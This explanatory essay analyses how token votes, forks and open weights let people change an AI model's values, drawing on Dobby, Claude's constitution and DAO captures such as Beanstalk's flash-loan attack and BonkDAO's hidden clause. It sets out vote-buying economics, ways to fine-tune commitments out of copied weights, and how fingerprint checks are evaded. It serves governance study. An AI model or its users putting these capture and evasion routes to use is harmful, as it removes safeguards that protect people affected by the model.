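# Who can amend an AI's values in token-governed and forkable networks

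## What it means to amend an AI's values when anyone can vote or copy

Most people who use AI use a system that a single company trains, hosts and can change. A smaller set of projects spreads those powers over a network that anyone may join. People who hold tradable tokens can vote on the rules, and anyone can download the model. One example is Dobby, a family of language models that the crypto-AI organisation Sentient released in early 2025. Sentient trained it to favour personal freedom and cryptocurrency, and to keep those opinions when users push against them. On the page for the largest version, *Dobby-Unhinged-Llama-3.3-70B*, the developers promise that the community "will own Dobby and govern how Dobby evolves", through feedback, voting and contributed data. Anyone can download the model's files from the same page.

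Sentient's token voting is still a plan, and Own Your Mind, an unsigned site that rates such projects, listed it as inactive in spring 2026. According to a Sentient press release, early participants received a digital certificate of part-ownership and some "fingerprints", secret question-and-answer pairs that help to prove where a copy of the model came from. The plan still illustrates the general problem. If holders vote to keep Dobby's values as they are, a newcomer might buy enough votes to reverse the decision, and somebody else might ignore the vote and retrain a copy at home.

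### Tokens, votes and copies

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain without a central authority. *SoK* (Lui, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI projects built on blockchains, describes how the network gathers transactions into blocks, links each block to the previous one with cryptography, and uses a consensus mechanism so that the computers agree on the current state of the record. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that runs when its conditions are met. A network is permissionless if anyone can join, use and build on it without approval.

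A governance token is a tradable digital asset whose holders can vote on a network's rules or funds, usually with one vote per token. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) runs its rules and treasury on blockchain programs, and its members change them by voting. Weiss (2026), in *Crypto’s most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, likens most DAOs to public companies, since a member's influence depends on how much of the currency the member owns. In a DAO, however, software counts the votes and carries out the result. ENS, a naming service for blockchain addresses, works roughly this way. Every holder of its governance token may vote on major matters or delegate the vote, and stewards elected for a year handle daily business. Weiss also reports the standing complaint that this is "decentralization theater", because the vote is a formality if one person owns most of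 the tokens.

A fork is a copy of a network, program or model that continues under different rules, and a contentious fork is one made because people disagree. Usually no registrar decides which copy is the official one, so in practice it is whichever copy most users, exchanges and applications treat as real.

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called its weights, until the outputs look right. With an open-weight model, anyone can download those numbers, run them and change them. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and it can change the model's behaviour for a small fraction of what the original training cost. Sentient made Dobby by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. In Sentient's own comparison, Llama declined to write a post supporting Donald Trump's backing of crypto, while Dobby wrote an enthusiastic one that included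 an expletive.

### Where an AI's values sit

Amending an AI's values means changing its value specification (whatever determines how it is meant to behave), whether or not the change follows an agreed procedure. The specification has several parts, and different people may control each one.

| Place | Who can change it in a company-run model | Who can change it in a permissionless network |
|---|---|---|
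| Written document | The company | Token holders by vote, or whoever has the rights to edit the text |
| Training data | The company and its contractors | Contributors, and whoever filters and weights their contributions |
| Reward rule: the scores or payments that training pursues | The company | Whoever can change the payment code, and the participants who do the scoring |
| System prompt: instructions that precede every conversation | The company, and business customers within its limits | Each host that runs the model |
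| Weights | The company alone, if it keeps them private | The publisher for the official copy, anyone for a copy of their own |
| Name or address that users consult | The company | Whoever holds the keys to the website, model page or registry |

The written document is the easiest part to see, but it has the least direct effect on behaviour. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a constitution for them and treats it as the "final authority" on how Claude should be and behave. The text takes effect through training. Claude models use it to write example conversations and rank possible answers, and Anthropic trains later models on the results. The company also warns that a model's outputs may depart from the document. Amending the text therefore changes behaviour only later, if at all. A DAO that voted through a new charter for its model would face the same delay and uncertainty,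 and somebody would have to pay for the training.

How far a community can amend a model's values through training data depends heavily on who chose the data the model was already trained on. *Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025), the paper that sets out Sentient's programme, proposes using smart contracts to collect a community's opinions and weight each member's values by stake, meaning the tokens that member has committed. Dobby's own data came from a small campaign without smart contracts. Dobby is also built on Meta's Llama, and the European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.3* entry lists Llama's training data as undisclosed. The community can therefore vote on the data added to make Dobby, but it cannot inspect or vote on the data Meta used.

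A network differs most from a company in its reward rule. Lui and colleagues formally describe a network in which "miners" supply data, computing power or trained models, "validators" check these contributions, an incentive mechanism pays for them, and a governance function decides on changes to the protocol and on who may validate. Bittensor, the largest such network, pays participants in its own token. Miners who want to earn will train their models towards whatever the validators score highly. Someone who alters the scoring can therefore change what the network's models do without editing any document or weights.

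Changing the system prompt is the quickest way to amend an AI's values because it requires no training. Lawfare notes that Anthropic publishes its system prompts, while other laboratories keep theirs private. In a permissionless network, each host writes its own, so two people who use the same model through different hosts may encounter different values.

A model's name is part of its specification because it determines which version a user gets. Most users will never compare weights. They type a web address or pick a familiar name from a list, and whoever controls that address or listing can put a different model behind it. Even if token holders voted for one version, Sentient's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face could still serve another.

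### What a company can do to its own model

Company-run AI is the natural point of comparison, and on paper it looks bad. *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One*, an essay by a former head of growth at a large DAO, points out that Anthropic could change Claude's constitution tomorrow. The constitution of the Arbitrum DAO, which governs a blockchain, can change only through a 37-day process that requires a majority vote with at least 4.5 percent participation and leaves a record anyone can check. (Lesser, operational decisions need 3 percent and 27 days.) The essay also cites xAI's chatbot Grok as a warning. In July 2025 Elon Musk, who owns xAI, announced an improvement to Grok, and within days it was praising Hitler. The author believes that Grok was working as its maker intended. The episode doesn't establish that, but it does show that a company can very quickly change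 a public model for the worse without needing anyone's permission.

Anthropic has also placed few limits on its own power to change its AI's values. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that the document doesn't settle who is in charge of changes or who has to approve them, and that it describes itself as likely to change in important ways. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) does say that Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. But Anthropic can rewrite that passage and train the next model on the new wording.

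Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company's stock-market filing creates one special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold this share through a company of their own. Public buyers share the other 49.9 percent however many shares they own, so they can never outvote the founders. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. However, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which makes it a weaker check than it sounds, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

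This arrangement gives very few people control over Claude's values, and nobody can buy that control by buying Anthropic's public stock. A governance token lets more people take part and puts control up for sale.

The Arbitrum comparison also favors DAOs less than it first appears to. According to the essay, participation was about ten percent, and one allocation of funds passed because its proposers held enough tokens. A slow procedure gives opponents time to object, but they still need the votes to win.

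There is also a case for keeping amendment easy. Mowshowitz thinks it is clearly too early to make Claude's constitution hard to change, because it is at best a second draft about problems nobody has faced before. He would settle for the company promising to consult certain people and the latest Claude model, and to disclose publicly whenever it overrides them. A procedure that makes the first version of a value specification hard to change also makes any mistakes in it hard to correct. Durability is therefore worth having only if the values are worth keeping, and none of the mechanisms below provides a way to determine whether they are.

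### Two routes to an amendment

In a network with both votes and open weights, a person who wants different values can take either of two routes.

One way to change an AI's values is capture, which means gaining enough control over the official amendment procedure to change the official version. This doesn't require hacking. a16z crypto's *DAO governance attacks, and how to avoid them*, written for the research arm of a venture capital firm, concentrates on attackers who acquire votes legitimately and then use them for their own benefit. The entrepreneur Justin Sun bought about 30 percent of the tokens of Steem, a blockchain for social media, from one of its founders, and his side took over the network after a long fight. An attacker on Beanstalk, a project that issued a dollar-linked currency, borrowed the votes, passed a proposal immediately and took $182 million.

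The underlying difficulty is that a market cannot sort buyers by motive. Someone who loves the project and someone who means to loot it both buy large quantities at rising prices. Cryptography does not help, because both buyers' signatures are genuine and both follow the rules. As a16z crypto describes the trade-off, the easier it is for members to gain influence, the easier it is for an attacker to gain it too.

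The other route is copying. A dissatisfied person downloads the weights, fine-tunes them and runs or publishes the result, leaving the official version unchanged. Oh and colleagues concede that open access lets anyone easily retrain a community's model to different values, and that earlier attempts to build in resistance had little success. They propose that a host who wants the model sign a contract and lock up a deposit. Testers then pose as ordinary users and ask the host's service the secret fingerprint questions. If the answers identify it as the community's model, and the model no longer holds the community's values, the host loses the deposit.

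That might deter a business with a deposit and a reputation to lose, but not a person who never signed an agreement. Anyone who downloads the 70-billion-parameter Dobby from Hugging Face accepts Meta's licence but posts no deposit, so they have nothing to forfeit. The fingerprints are also unreliable. In October 2026, Sentient announced a public benchmark for them after researchers found ways around nearly every method they tested, including Sentient's own (Sentient, 2026).

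Companies mostly prevent others from copying their models by keeping the weights private. But Anthropic has put Claude's constitution in the public domain, so a rival is free to delete a paragraph and train a different model on the rest, though it still won't have Claude's weights.

### Three meanings of a lasting commitment

Capture and copying threaten different things, and a promise that an AI's values "cannot change" may refer to any of three conditions:

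1. A commitment is *secure* if nobody can change the official version against its rules or purpose.
2. A commitment is *exclusive* if no changed version exists.
3. A commitment is *prevalent* if changed versions exist but few people use them.

The definition of security includes the words "or purpose" because of people like Sun. A buyer who wins a vote has followed the rules but may still have defeated their purpose.

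Llama's refusal to write that post about Trump and crypto, treated as the commitment, shows how the meanings differ. Sentient's retraining didn't change Meta's official files, so it didn't affect the commitment's security. It did end the commitment's exclusivity, because Dobby writes the post. As for prevalence, the Hugging Face page in March 2026 showed 87 downloads of the large Dobby in a month, which suggests that this version had very few users. But one download can serve thousands of users through another website, and the same page listed Dobby as one of 224 fine-tuned versions of the Llama model, any of which may also have dropped the refusal. Another 44 models had blended Dobby's weights with those of other models.

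If a network's charter forbids its model to help with surveillance, an investor who buys most of the tokens can vote the ban away, so the commitment is not secure. But if the losing side kept the old weights, published them under a new name and took most of the users along, the ban would still apply to the model most people use. The two sides might dispute for a while which version is official.

### Evidence from money and software

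The evidence on these questions comes from theory about voting and the right to leave, reports of captured token votes, the history of DAOs' own constitutions, blockchains that split in two, laboratory attempts to retrain open-weight models, and the record of the AI networks now running. Most of it concerns money and software, so applying it to AI requires an argument in each case. Some of the differences between those cases and AI are large.

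A copied AI model works even if only one person uses it, whereas a forked currency with one user is worth little because a coin has value only if other people accept it. If users stay with the main chain after a blockchain splits, that is some evidence about which version of a model most people would use, at least for models that people use through shared services. It is almost no evidence about whether anyone is running another version, and for a dangerous capability, a single private copy may matter most.

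Tampering with a model is also harder to notice than theft from a treasury, which shows in the balance within minutes. An attacker who alters a model's weights makes slight changes to billions of numbers that no token holder can read, and the new behaviour might appear only on rare questions. Delays and vetoes work well against theft, but they depend on somebody noticing in time. And while a smart contract does what its code specifies as soon as a vote passes, a model trained on a newly amended document may go on behaving much as it did before.

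## Theory: what votes, entrenched rules and the right to leave can protect

Suppose again that a network's charter forbids its model to help with surveillance, and an outsider wants to remove the ban. A majority of the tokens voted can remove it. Whether the ban survives depends on what those votes cost, how willing holders are to part with them, whether another rule prevents a majority from removing the ban, and what the losing side can do afterwards.

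### The price of capture

a16z crypto treats an attack on a DAO as a business venture. The profit is the value of the attack, minus the cost of acquiring votes, minus the cost of using them. Tokens keep some resale value, so the real price of the votes is the loss on buying and reselling them. An attack therefore pays when

*G* > *N* × (*b* − *s*) + *F*

where *G* is the attacker's gain, *N* the number of tokens needed, *b* the average price paid, *s* the average resale price, and *F* the fees and other expenses. Suppose the outsider needs a million tokens, pays $12 each as the buying drives the price up, and gets $7 each when selling afterwards. With $200,000 in fees, the attack pays if lifting the ban is worth more than $5.2 million.

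The number of tokens needed to decide a vote may be small because most holders don't vote. Many DAOs run on the Ethereum blockchain. Its co-founder Buterin reports in his essay collection *Proof of Stake* that turnout in one prominent poll of Ethereum's coin holders was 4.5 percent. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which half of all tokens go unused and ordinary voters favour a proposal by about two to one, but large holders with 12.6 percent of the tokens can defeat it. Ordinary voters cast 24.9 percent of all tokens for the proposal and 12.5 percent against, and the large holders raise the opposition to 25.1 percent.

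An attacker can also avoid most of the resale loss by borrowing the tokens instead of buying them. Some lending services let customers borrow one currency by putting up another as collateral. Buterin points out that someone who borrows governance tokens, votes and returns them loses nothing if the vote ruins their price, because the lender bears the fall. At 10 percent annual interest, borrowing $12 million worth of tokens for a month costs $100,000, so the attack now costs $300,000 with fees. Buying the tokens while betting an equal amount on a fall in their price has a similar effect.

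Some DAOs respond by making voters lock up their tokens for a time. Buterin compares such locks to a newspaper's paywall, because a contract can get around them by holding the locked tokens and issuing tradable receipts. a16z crypto suggests giving holders benefits that an attacker has no use for, such as admission to events, so that holders ask a higher price. It also suggests limiting what a vote can do. At the exchange Uniswap, for example, voters control only the distribution of its tokens and a fee of 0.05 percent, according to Buterin.

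Such a cap works well against theft, because a thief can't take more than the vote can spend. It does nothing against a buyer whose gain lies outside the network. A surveillance contractor wants the model's help, a government may want kinder answers about itself, and a rich donor may have strong convictions. None of them needs money from the treasury, so *G* would stay the same even if the network abolished its voters' spending powers. The only cap that would help is one that stops voters from changing the model's values, and its protection would depend on whether the voters could remove it.

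The other side of the inequality, the attacker's loss on the tokens, changes too. Emptying a treasury usually crashes the token's price, which makes the attacker's remaining tokens hard to sell. Lifting a surveillance ban might not affect the price at all, and if it brought in paying customers, the attacker could resell the tokens at a profit.

It helps the defenders that an attacker who wants the ban to stay lifted has to keep a majority, or the next vote may restore it, whereas a thief needs one only for a moment. Tying up $12 million that could earn 5 percent elsewhere costs $600,000 a year. That might deter the contractor, but probably not a government. An attacker who can use the majority to lock in the new values avoids this cost.

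### Why holders would sell their votes cheaply

The outsider may be able to buy votes without acquiring any tokens. A governance token combines a financial stake with a vote, and Buterin argues that the two are easy to separate. He imagines a contract that accepts deposits of tokens, auctions their voting rights every day and pays the proceeds to the depositors, who keep their financial stake.

In his model of the holder's choice, *D* is what the holder loses if the attacker's proposal passes, *p* is the chance that this one vote decides the result, and *B* is the bribe. A holder who sells the vote loses *p* × *D* on average, so a self-interested holder sells whenever *B* is larger.

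Suppose 10,000 people hold equal shares and each would lose $100 if the proposal passed. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of casting the deciding vote, the expected cost of selling their vote is 10 cents, so any offer slightly above that is worth taking. A buyer can then get a majority of 5,001 votes for about $500, and the holders together lose $1 million. Each sale also imposes an expected loss of about $1,000 on the other 9,999 holders, so trades that are worthwhile for each seller leave the group far worse off.

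The result depends heavily on what holders believe about one another. If all 10,000 voted by tossing a fair coin, each would have about a one in 125 chance of casting the deciding vote, and buying a majority would cost about $4,000. If each were 51 percent likely to vote one way, the chance would be roughly one in 1,000, as assumed above. At 55 percent, both the chance and the price are practically zero. Bribery can also become cheaper when holders expect others to sell, because they conclude that their own vote won't matter and ask for less.

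In the discussion under Buterin's *Votes as buy orders*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, one reader objected that voters with doctorates in game theory wouldn't fall for the trick. Another replied that such voters might be the only ones who did, since taking the money is rational even if nobody else takes it. The second reader is right as long as nobody expects a near tie and the attacker pays whether or not the proposal passes.

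Self-interest is a weaker assumption, particularly when the vote concerns values. People's scruples about selling a vote don't weaken as their chance of deciding the outcome falls. Someone who would be ashamed to sell for less than $50 wants $50 whether that chance is one in 1,000 or one in a million, so buying the votes of 5,001 such people costs about $250,000. People may well feel more strongly about surveillance than about an exchange fee. But scruples protect a vote only if the holder notices the sale. Buterin observes that an exchange can pay attractive interest on deposited tokens and then vote with them as it likes. A depositor who sees only an interest rate has no reason to feel ashamed.

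The model also assumes that holders can't act together. A single investor with 20 percent of the tokens would bear $200,000 of the $1 million loss and would often decide the vote, so an attacker would have to offer something like $100,000 for that one block. Buterin thinks outright bribery has been rarer than the model predicts for three reasons: large, coordinated holdings, community spirit, and immature markets for borrowing and renting votes. He expects community spirit to fade and the markets to mature, and he notes that holdings must become less concentrated for DAOs to become fairer. Fábrega and colleagues prove a related result in their own model, where the risk of systematic bribery rises as a DAO becomes more decentralized. Concentrated holdings reduce that risk, but they also leave a few large holders in control of the network.

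Secret ballots are the classic remedy for vote buying, because a buyer who can't check how somebody voted has no reason to pay. Manzano Kharman and Smyth (2024), in *Perils of current DAO governance*, point out that most blockchain votes are public, so a contract can pay sellers automatically once they comply. Secrecy is difficult to add. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) argues that vote buying and coercion threaten every system in which users create their own keys on unsupervised equipment, whatever identity checks the system adds. Buterin suggests letting owners secretly replace their voting keys, so that a buyer can never be sure a purchased key still works. This requires either a trusted operator or elaborate cryptography, and it fails if an exchange has held the key from the start.

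*An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* reports that several vote-buying platforms have opened, so bribery is no longer only theoretical. In January 2026, Buterin still described token voting as vulnerable to capture, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026).

The problem is worse for an AI's values, because *D* counts only the token holder's loss. Most of the people a surveillance model would harm hold no tokens, so they would have no vote to sell or withhold. If lifting the ban on surveillance cost each holder $1, a majority of votes could be bought for about $5.

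The same gap weakens the remedy in *Votes as buy orders*. Under that scheme, anyone who votes for a proposal must offer to buy as many tokens as they voted with, at 80 percent of the current price, for a week after it passes. Holders who voted against can accept the offer, so an attacker who ruins the token has to buy out the opposition. Readers objected that an attacker could still take up to a fifth of the token's value, and that the extra expense would discourage people who already seldom vote. The more basic problem for values is that if the price stays above 80 percent, nobody has a reason to accept the offers, and the attacker pays nothing for the change.

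### Rules that protect other rules

An obvious way to protect the ban from cheap votes is to rule out amending it by vote. Lawyers call this entrenchment, and they have long known that it fails if the rule protecting the ban can itself be repealed. Suppose rule 1 bans surveillance, rule 2 forbids any amendment of rule 1, and rule 3 lets a majority amend everything else. A majority can repeal rule 2 and then rule 1 without breaking any rule.

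The constitutional scholar Roznai (2014) writes that most unamendable clauses in real constitutions have this gap, since they don't protect themselves and legislators can in practice amend them. The philosopher Peter Suber describes an example from New Mexico in *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*. Section 5 of the state's amending article allows changes to section 1 only through a constitutional convention, but doesn't protect section 5 itself. In 1970 the state's attorney general ruled that an ordinary amendment could repeal section 5, yet attempts to do so failed in 1965, 1970 and 1971. The gap did no harm while voters were unwilling to use it, but token holders who sell their votes cheaply offer less protection.

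Drafters can close the gap by adding "nor may anyone amend this sentence". Whether that works is an old puzzle. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued in 1969 that an amending rule can't even amend itself. In the reconstruction by Suber, in *Self-Application*, the argument treats an amendment as a logical deduction:

1. The existing rule makes an amendment valid only if it meets condition K1, say a three-quarters vote.
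2. A proposal to replace K1 with a different condition, K2, passes by a three-quarters vote.
3. So the new rule is valid, and amendments are now valid only if they meet K2.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, which cannot happen in a valid deduction from consistent premises. The natural objection is that the two rules hold at different times. Ross's defenders answer that the new rule gets all its authority from the old one, so the old one must remain among the premises.

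Suber accepts that the contradiction is real but denies that it matters. Forty-seven American states have amended their own amending clauses, and nobody challenged those amendments in court on this ground. On his account, law is whatever officials and citizens accept as law. Even a perfectly self-protecting clause therefore lasts only as long as people keep accepting it.

Software is closer to Ross's picture. If a smart contract contains no function for changing a rule, no majority can change that rule. But many contracts contain such a function because their developers expect to fix bugs. Suppose the network requires 80 percent of votes to lift the surveillance ban, but lets a simple majority install a new voting program. An attacker with 51 percent can install a program that requires only 51 percent for everything, then lift the ban. The ban is only as safe as the easiest way to change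 it, so the 80 percent requirement must also cover changes to the voting program and to the requirement itself.

Even then, a higher threshold is a poor defence if votes are cheap. In the example of the 10,000 holders, raising the threshold from a bare majority to 80 percent increases the attacker's cost from about $500 to $800. A higher threshold helps a great deal if more than a fifth of the holders would refuse to sell at any price, but those holders could also block the correction of a mistake.

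The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished between lawmakers with "continuing" power, who can do everything except limit their own future power, and those with "self-embracing" power, who can give some of it up for good. If token holders have only continuing power, they can't make a promise that binds their successors. If their power is self-embracing, an attacker who rents a majority of tokens for one afternoon can make new values permanent, and no longer has to pay every year to keep control. A network that wants to lock in good values therefore has to decide who can make values permanent, and when.

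Courts outside the amending procedure can help protect national constitutions. According to *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, 53 percent of the constitutions enacted between 1989 and 2013 contained unamendable provisions, and courts in India, the Czech Republic, Turkey and Brazil may strike down amendments that violate them. A network could give a council a similar veto, but if token holders elect the council, whoever buys the votes will eventually control it too. Researchers dispute how much formal amendment rules matter even for states. Some empirical studies conclude that they make no difference. Tsebelis, a political scientist who has built an index of constitutional rigidity for 94 democracies, attributes that finding to faulty variables and methods.

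People can also get around a rule without changing its text. Bitcoin's best-known commitment, that there will never be more than 21 million coins, looks easy to write into code. Buterin shows how developers could break it without touching that line. They could create a second currency, "Bjtcoin", also with 21 million units, and let the network swap one for the other in payments. The two would soon be interchangeable, and the supply would in effect be 42 million. He concludes that communities should keep such norms mainly in people's heads, where they can judge a change by its spirit. A surveillance ban, which is far vaguer than a number, could be evaded in a similar way. Voters could leave it in the charter but change the reward rule so that the network pays more for models that identify faces.

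### Forking as a way out

If neither votes nor rules can protect people who lose a decision, they can still leave. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman described how members of a declining organisation can complain and try to change it (voice) or go elsewhere (exit). A fork is an unusually strong form of exit, because those who leave take a working copy with them.

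With a currency, however, leaving does a user little good unless others leave too. Imagine 100 users who all want the surveillance ban back. Each gets one point for every other user on the same version, and 20 points for being on a version with the ban. If everybody stays with the captor, each gets 99. A user who forks alone gets 20. If all 100 forked together, each would get 119, but nobody wants to go first. Once 40 have moved, the next user gets 60 by joining them and 59 by staying, so the rest follow.

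Economists call this a coordination game, meaning that the best choice depends on what others choose and more than one outcome can be stable. Bruno Biais and co-authors analysed blockchains this way in *The Blockchain Folk Theorem* (2019) and found stable outcomes in which everyone follows a single chain, and others in which forks persist. Cathy Barrera and Stephanie Hurder treat software upgrades as a coordination game too. The theory doesn't predict which outcome will occur, so the signals people watch matter a great deal. Buterin compares governance to a set of go and stop flags that people obey because they expect others to.

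Defaults matter for the same reason. In some networks a successful vote changes the software automatically, and dissenters have to organise a fork to keep the old rules. In others votes are advisory, and each user must choose to install the change. Buterin prefers advisory votes partly because people can ignore the result if the community comes to believe that somebody bought it. An AI network can likewise switch its official address to the new weights as soon as a vote passes, or let each host decide whether to download them.

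Buterin also claims that the right to fork deters capture by making it worth less. Suppose control of the model would be worth $8 million to the surveillance contractor if every user stayed, and proportionally less if some left. At the original cost of $5.2 million, the contractor would expect to lose money if it thought more than 35 percent of users would leave. A fork can also cancel the tokens that voted for the attack, as happened when part of the Steem community left to form Hive. Anyone who had lent tokens to the attacker would lose them in the new version, so lenders would have reason to charge much more for the borrowed majority described earlier.

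The threat has limits, some of which Buterin describes. Users of a captured base network such as Tezos can fork away with no loss beyond the trouble of coordinating. MakerDAO, a lending project, holds other people's assets in its contracts. If an attacker captured it, the community could start a new MakerDAO but would lose the assets in the old one. Buterin therefore recommends long delays before a decision takes effect, perhaps 90 days, so that people can leave first. Manzano Kharman and Smyth add that a fork can reverse the record of an election but can't recover assets that the attacker has already cashed out. People who fork an AI network can copy its weights, but its treasury, contracts for computing power and official web address stay with whoever won the vote.

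A captor can also avoid a mass departure by changing the model's values a little each month, so that no single month gives 40 users a reason to move at once. Hirschman also noticed that easy exit can weaken voice. The people who care most about the surveillance ban are likely to leave first, and if they sell their tokens when they go, the captor gains more control over the official version.

### Where coins and models differ

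The forking game has a different outcome for a model because a model, unlike a coin, is useful to someone who uses it alone. Suppose the model gives each user 80 points regardless of who else uses it, and each other user adds only a tenth of a point. Staying with the captor is then worth about 90 points, while leaving alone, with the ban restored, is worth 100, so a user gains by leaving without waiting for 40 others to leave too.

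If that is right, forking protects dissenters better in AI than in money, because anyone who wants the old values can keep the old weights. Forking also removes most of the protection that a commitment gets from being widely accepted, since someone can train the surveillance ban out of a private copy without votes or followers.

The best reply is that a model's user is less independent than this suggests. Running a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 gigabytes of memory at the usual two bytes per parameter. Most personal computers have less than that, so most people depend on someone else's servers. A private copy stops improving once downloaded unless its owner pays for further training. Ordinary users find models through popular apps and websites, and businesses want a supplier with a reputation. Servers, training, apps and suppliers all get cheaper or better when many people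 use the same version.

In the game, the disagreement is about how much each additional user is worth to the others. With 20 points at stake for the ban, a user does better by leaving, even if no one else does, as long as each other user adds less than about a fifth of a point. Above that, the coordination problem returns, and a captor can again count on people staying. The value probably varies a lot between users. A hospital that needs support, updates and a vendor it can sue may be nearly as tied to the official version as a coin holder is to the main chain, while a hobbyist with a good graphics card and a smaller model is hardly tied to it.

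The reply therefore gives some hope that a commitment will stay widespread, but no hope that every model in use will keep it. Someone who wants to run a single surveillance project on a model without the ban can rent servers for a week. They don't need next year's update, and they have good reason to avoid publicity.

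## Case reports: how token votes have been captured

People have tried to capture DAOs many times, nearly always for money. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) collects 28 incidents on four blockchains and sorts them by the weaknesses involved. In 14 of them, somebody bought, borrowed or already held enough tokens to influence a vote. Nine involved human-computer interaction, the review's term for the websites, proposal texts and habits that surround voting. Another nine involved faulty code, and four involved bribery. The figures total more than 28 because some incidents combined methods.

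A few of the incidents were accidents. Tally, a website that many DAO members use to vote, had a bug for nearly four months in 2021 that recorded votes against a proposal as votes in favour. Nobody has found evidence that it changed a result, but the affected members could not correct their votes afterwards.

Other attackers misled voters. In May 2023 somebody bought tokens in Tornado Cash, a service that hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments, and submitted a proposal that closely copied one the members had already accepted. The new version contained an added instruction that let it delete itself. After members approved it, the attacker deleted the proposal's code, put different code in its place and withdrew tokens from the DAO. Members could have found the instruction by reading the code carefully, but people voting on a new set of AI weights would have only tests to rely on.

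Companies that audit DAOs would mostly miss problems of this kind, so a clean audit is poor evidence that nobody can buy the vote. Feichtinger and colleagues found that almost all the critical flaws in the audit reports they reviewed were errors in code, whereas most real incidents exploited human or economic weaknesses. Only a few of the reports listed critical flaws, but the audits that found nothing critical also concentrated on code.

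The same researchers measured how exposed 26 DAOs were to takeover at the end of March 2024. On average, holders voted with only 5 percent of all tokens. Most of these DAOs count a token only if its owner has delegated it, to themselves or someone else, before voting begins. In three of them, a single delegate held most of the delegated votes. In six, at least one account owned more tokens than all holders had delegated, so its owner could have taken control by delegating those tokens just before a vote.

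On the exchange Uniswap, a buyer could not have found enough tokens to match the delegated votes of any DAO in the sample, and could have matched the average turnout in only two. But these figures leave out the large exchanges run by companies, where the attackers of Compound and BonkDAO, described below, bought many of their tokens.

### Beanstalk: a majority for one transaction

The attack on Beanstalk in April 2022 depended on a flash loan, which needs no collateral because the borrower repays it within the same blockchain transaction. If any step fails, including the repayment, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction and the lender loses nothing. A person with almost no money can therefore control a fortune for a moment. Wango, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Security and Liquidity*, describe how the attacker prepared:

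1. The attacker submitted a proposal that pointed to a program at an address where no program yet existed, so nobody could inspect it. The proposal claimed to donate money to Ukraine.
2. The attacker waited 24 hours, as Beanstalk's emergency procedure required.
3. In a single transaction on 17 April, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion, used it to obtain more than the necessary two-thirds of the votes, installed the program, passed the proposal, emptied the treasury and repaid the loan.

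Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million.

Beanstalk required a 24-hour delay and a two-thirds majority, but neither stopped the attacker. The attacker gained significant voting power only after the delay had ended, so members had no takeover to notice during it. The two-thirds requirement only meant that the attacker needed a larger loan, which lasted for seconds.

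The usual remedy is to count votes using balances recorded before voting starts. A flash loan ends with its transaction, so the borrowed tokens don't appear in the record unless the DAO takes it during that transaction. A delay of one block between the proposal and the record, about 12 seconds on Ethereum, is enough to prevent this. But it doesn't stop somebody who borrows tokens for a week, and it gives other holders no time to delegate their own tokens in response. A delay of several days gives them that time but slows decisions.

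This kind of delay leaves the final decision with token holders. After the attack, Beanstalk went further by adding a multisig, an account that acts only when a set number of named people sign. Those signers could stop a proposal that had won the vote.

### Indexed Finance and BonkDAO: buying from people who have stopped watching

Indexed Finance, a portfolio-management project, lost much of its following after a hack in October 2021, but its DAO still controlled some assets. Over ten hours on 16 November 2023, somebody bought its governance tokens, proposed to take control of those assets, voted for the proposal and sold the tokens. A founder appealed for help, and just enough holders voted against the proposal to defeat it. Cancelling the proposal would have been easier, but nobody did. Anyone could have cancelled it because the attacker, by selling early, had fallen below the number of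 tokens that a proposer must hold.

Members expected another attempt. They proposed to hand the assets to a program that nobody controlled, which would have put them out of reach forever. On 22 November a different account bought more tokens than the first attacker had and made a similar bid for control. This time its opponents did not have enough votes to defeat it. However, the members' proposal was a day older, so it would take effect first, and the new attacker had bought too late to vote on it. The two sides bargained through messages attached to Ethereum transactions. The attacker withdrew for about $10,000, and the DAO then gave control of the assets to a multisig run by former contributors.

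The threat to destroy the assets worked because the attacker wanted them. An AI network could similarly threaten to freeze its official weights permanently. That would stop a buyer who wanted to change the model's values, but it would also end updates.

In July 2026 an attacker used the same approach on a much larger treasury. BonkDAO manages funds for Bonk, a joke currency on the Solana blockchain. According to Halborn (2026), a security company, a proposal submitted on 30 June was presented as a reward for people who voted yes, but a hidden clause sent 4.43 trillion Bonk tokens to the attacker. The attacker spent about $4.4 million on tokens at the exchanges Bybit and Binance, enough to reach the quorum, the minimum vote needed for a valid decision. Only six other wallets voted over six days. The attacker cast 99.878 percent of the votes, and the DAO's software immediately paid out tokens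 worth about $20 million.

According to The Defiant's *BonkDAO Treasury Drained of $20M via Malicious Proposal*, BonkDAO said the attacker used a governance vote, not a software bug. BonkDAO notified the police and asked exchanges to help recover the money.

Halborn blames the low quorum and the lack of a timelock, a compulsory wait between a vote and its execution. The quorum was about 1 percent of all Bonk tokens. At the price the attacker paid, a 5 percent quorum would have meant tying up about $22 million to take $20 million. But the six other wallets together held only about a thousandth of 1 percent of the supply. If that was normal turnout, a 5 percent quorum would also have stopped every honest proposal. In a DAO where few people vote, a quorum lets the few large holders who can supply the missing votes decide what passes, or blocks every proposal if nobody can supply them.

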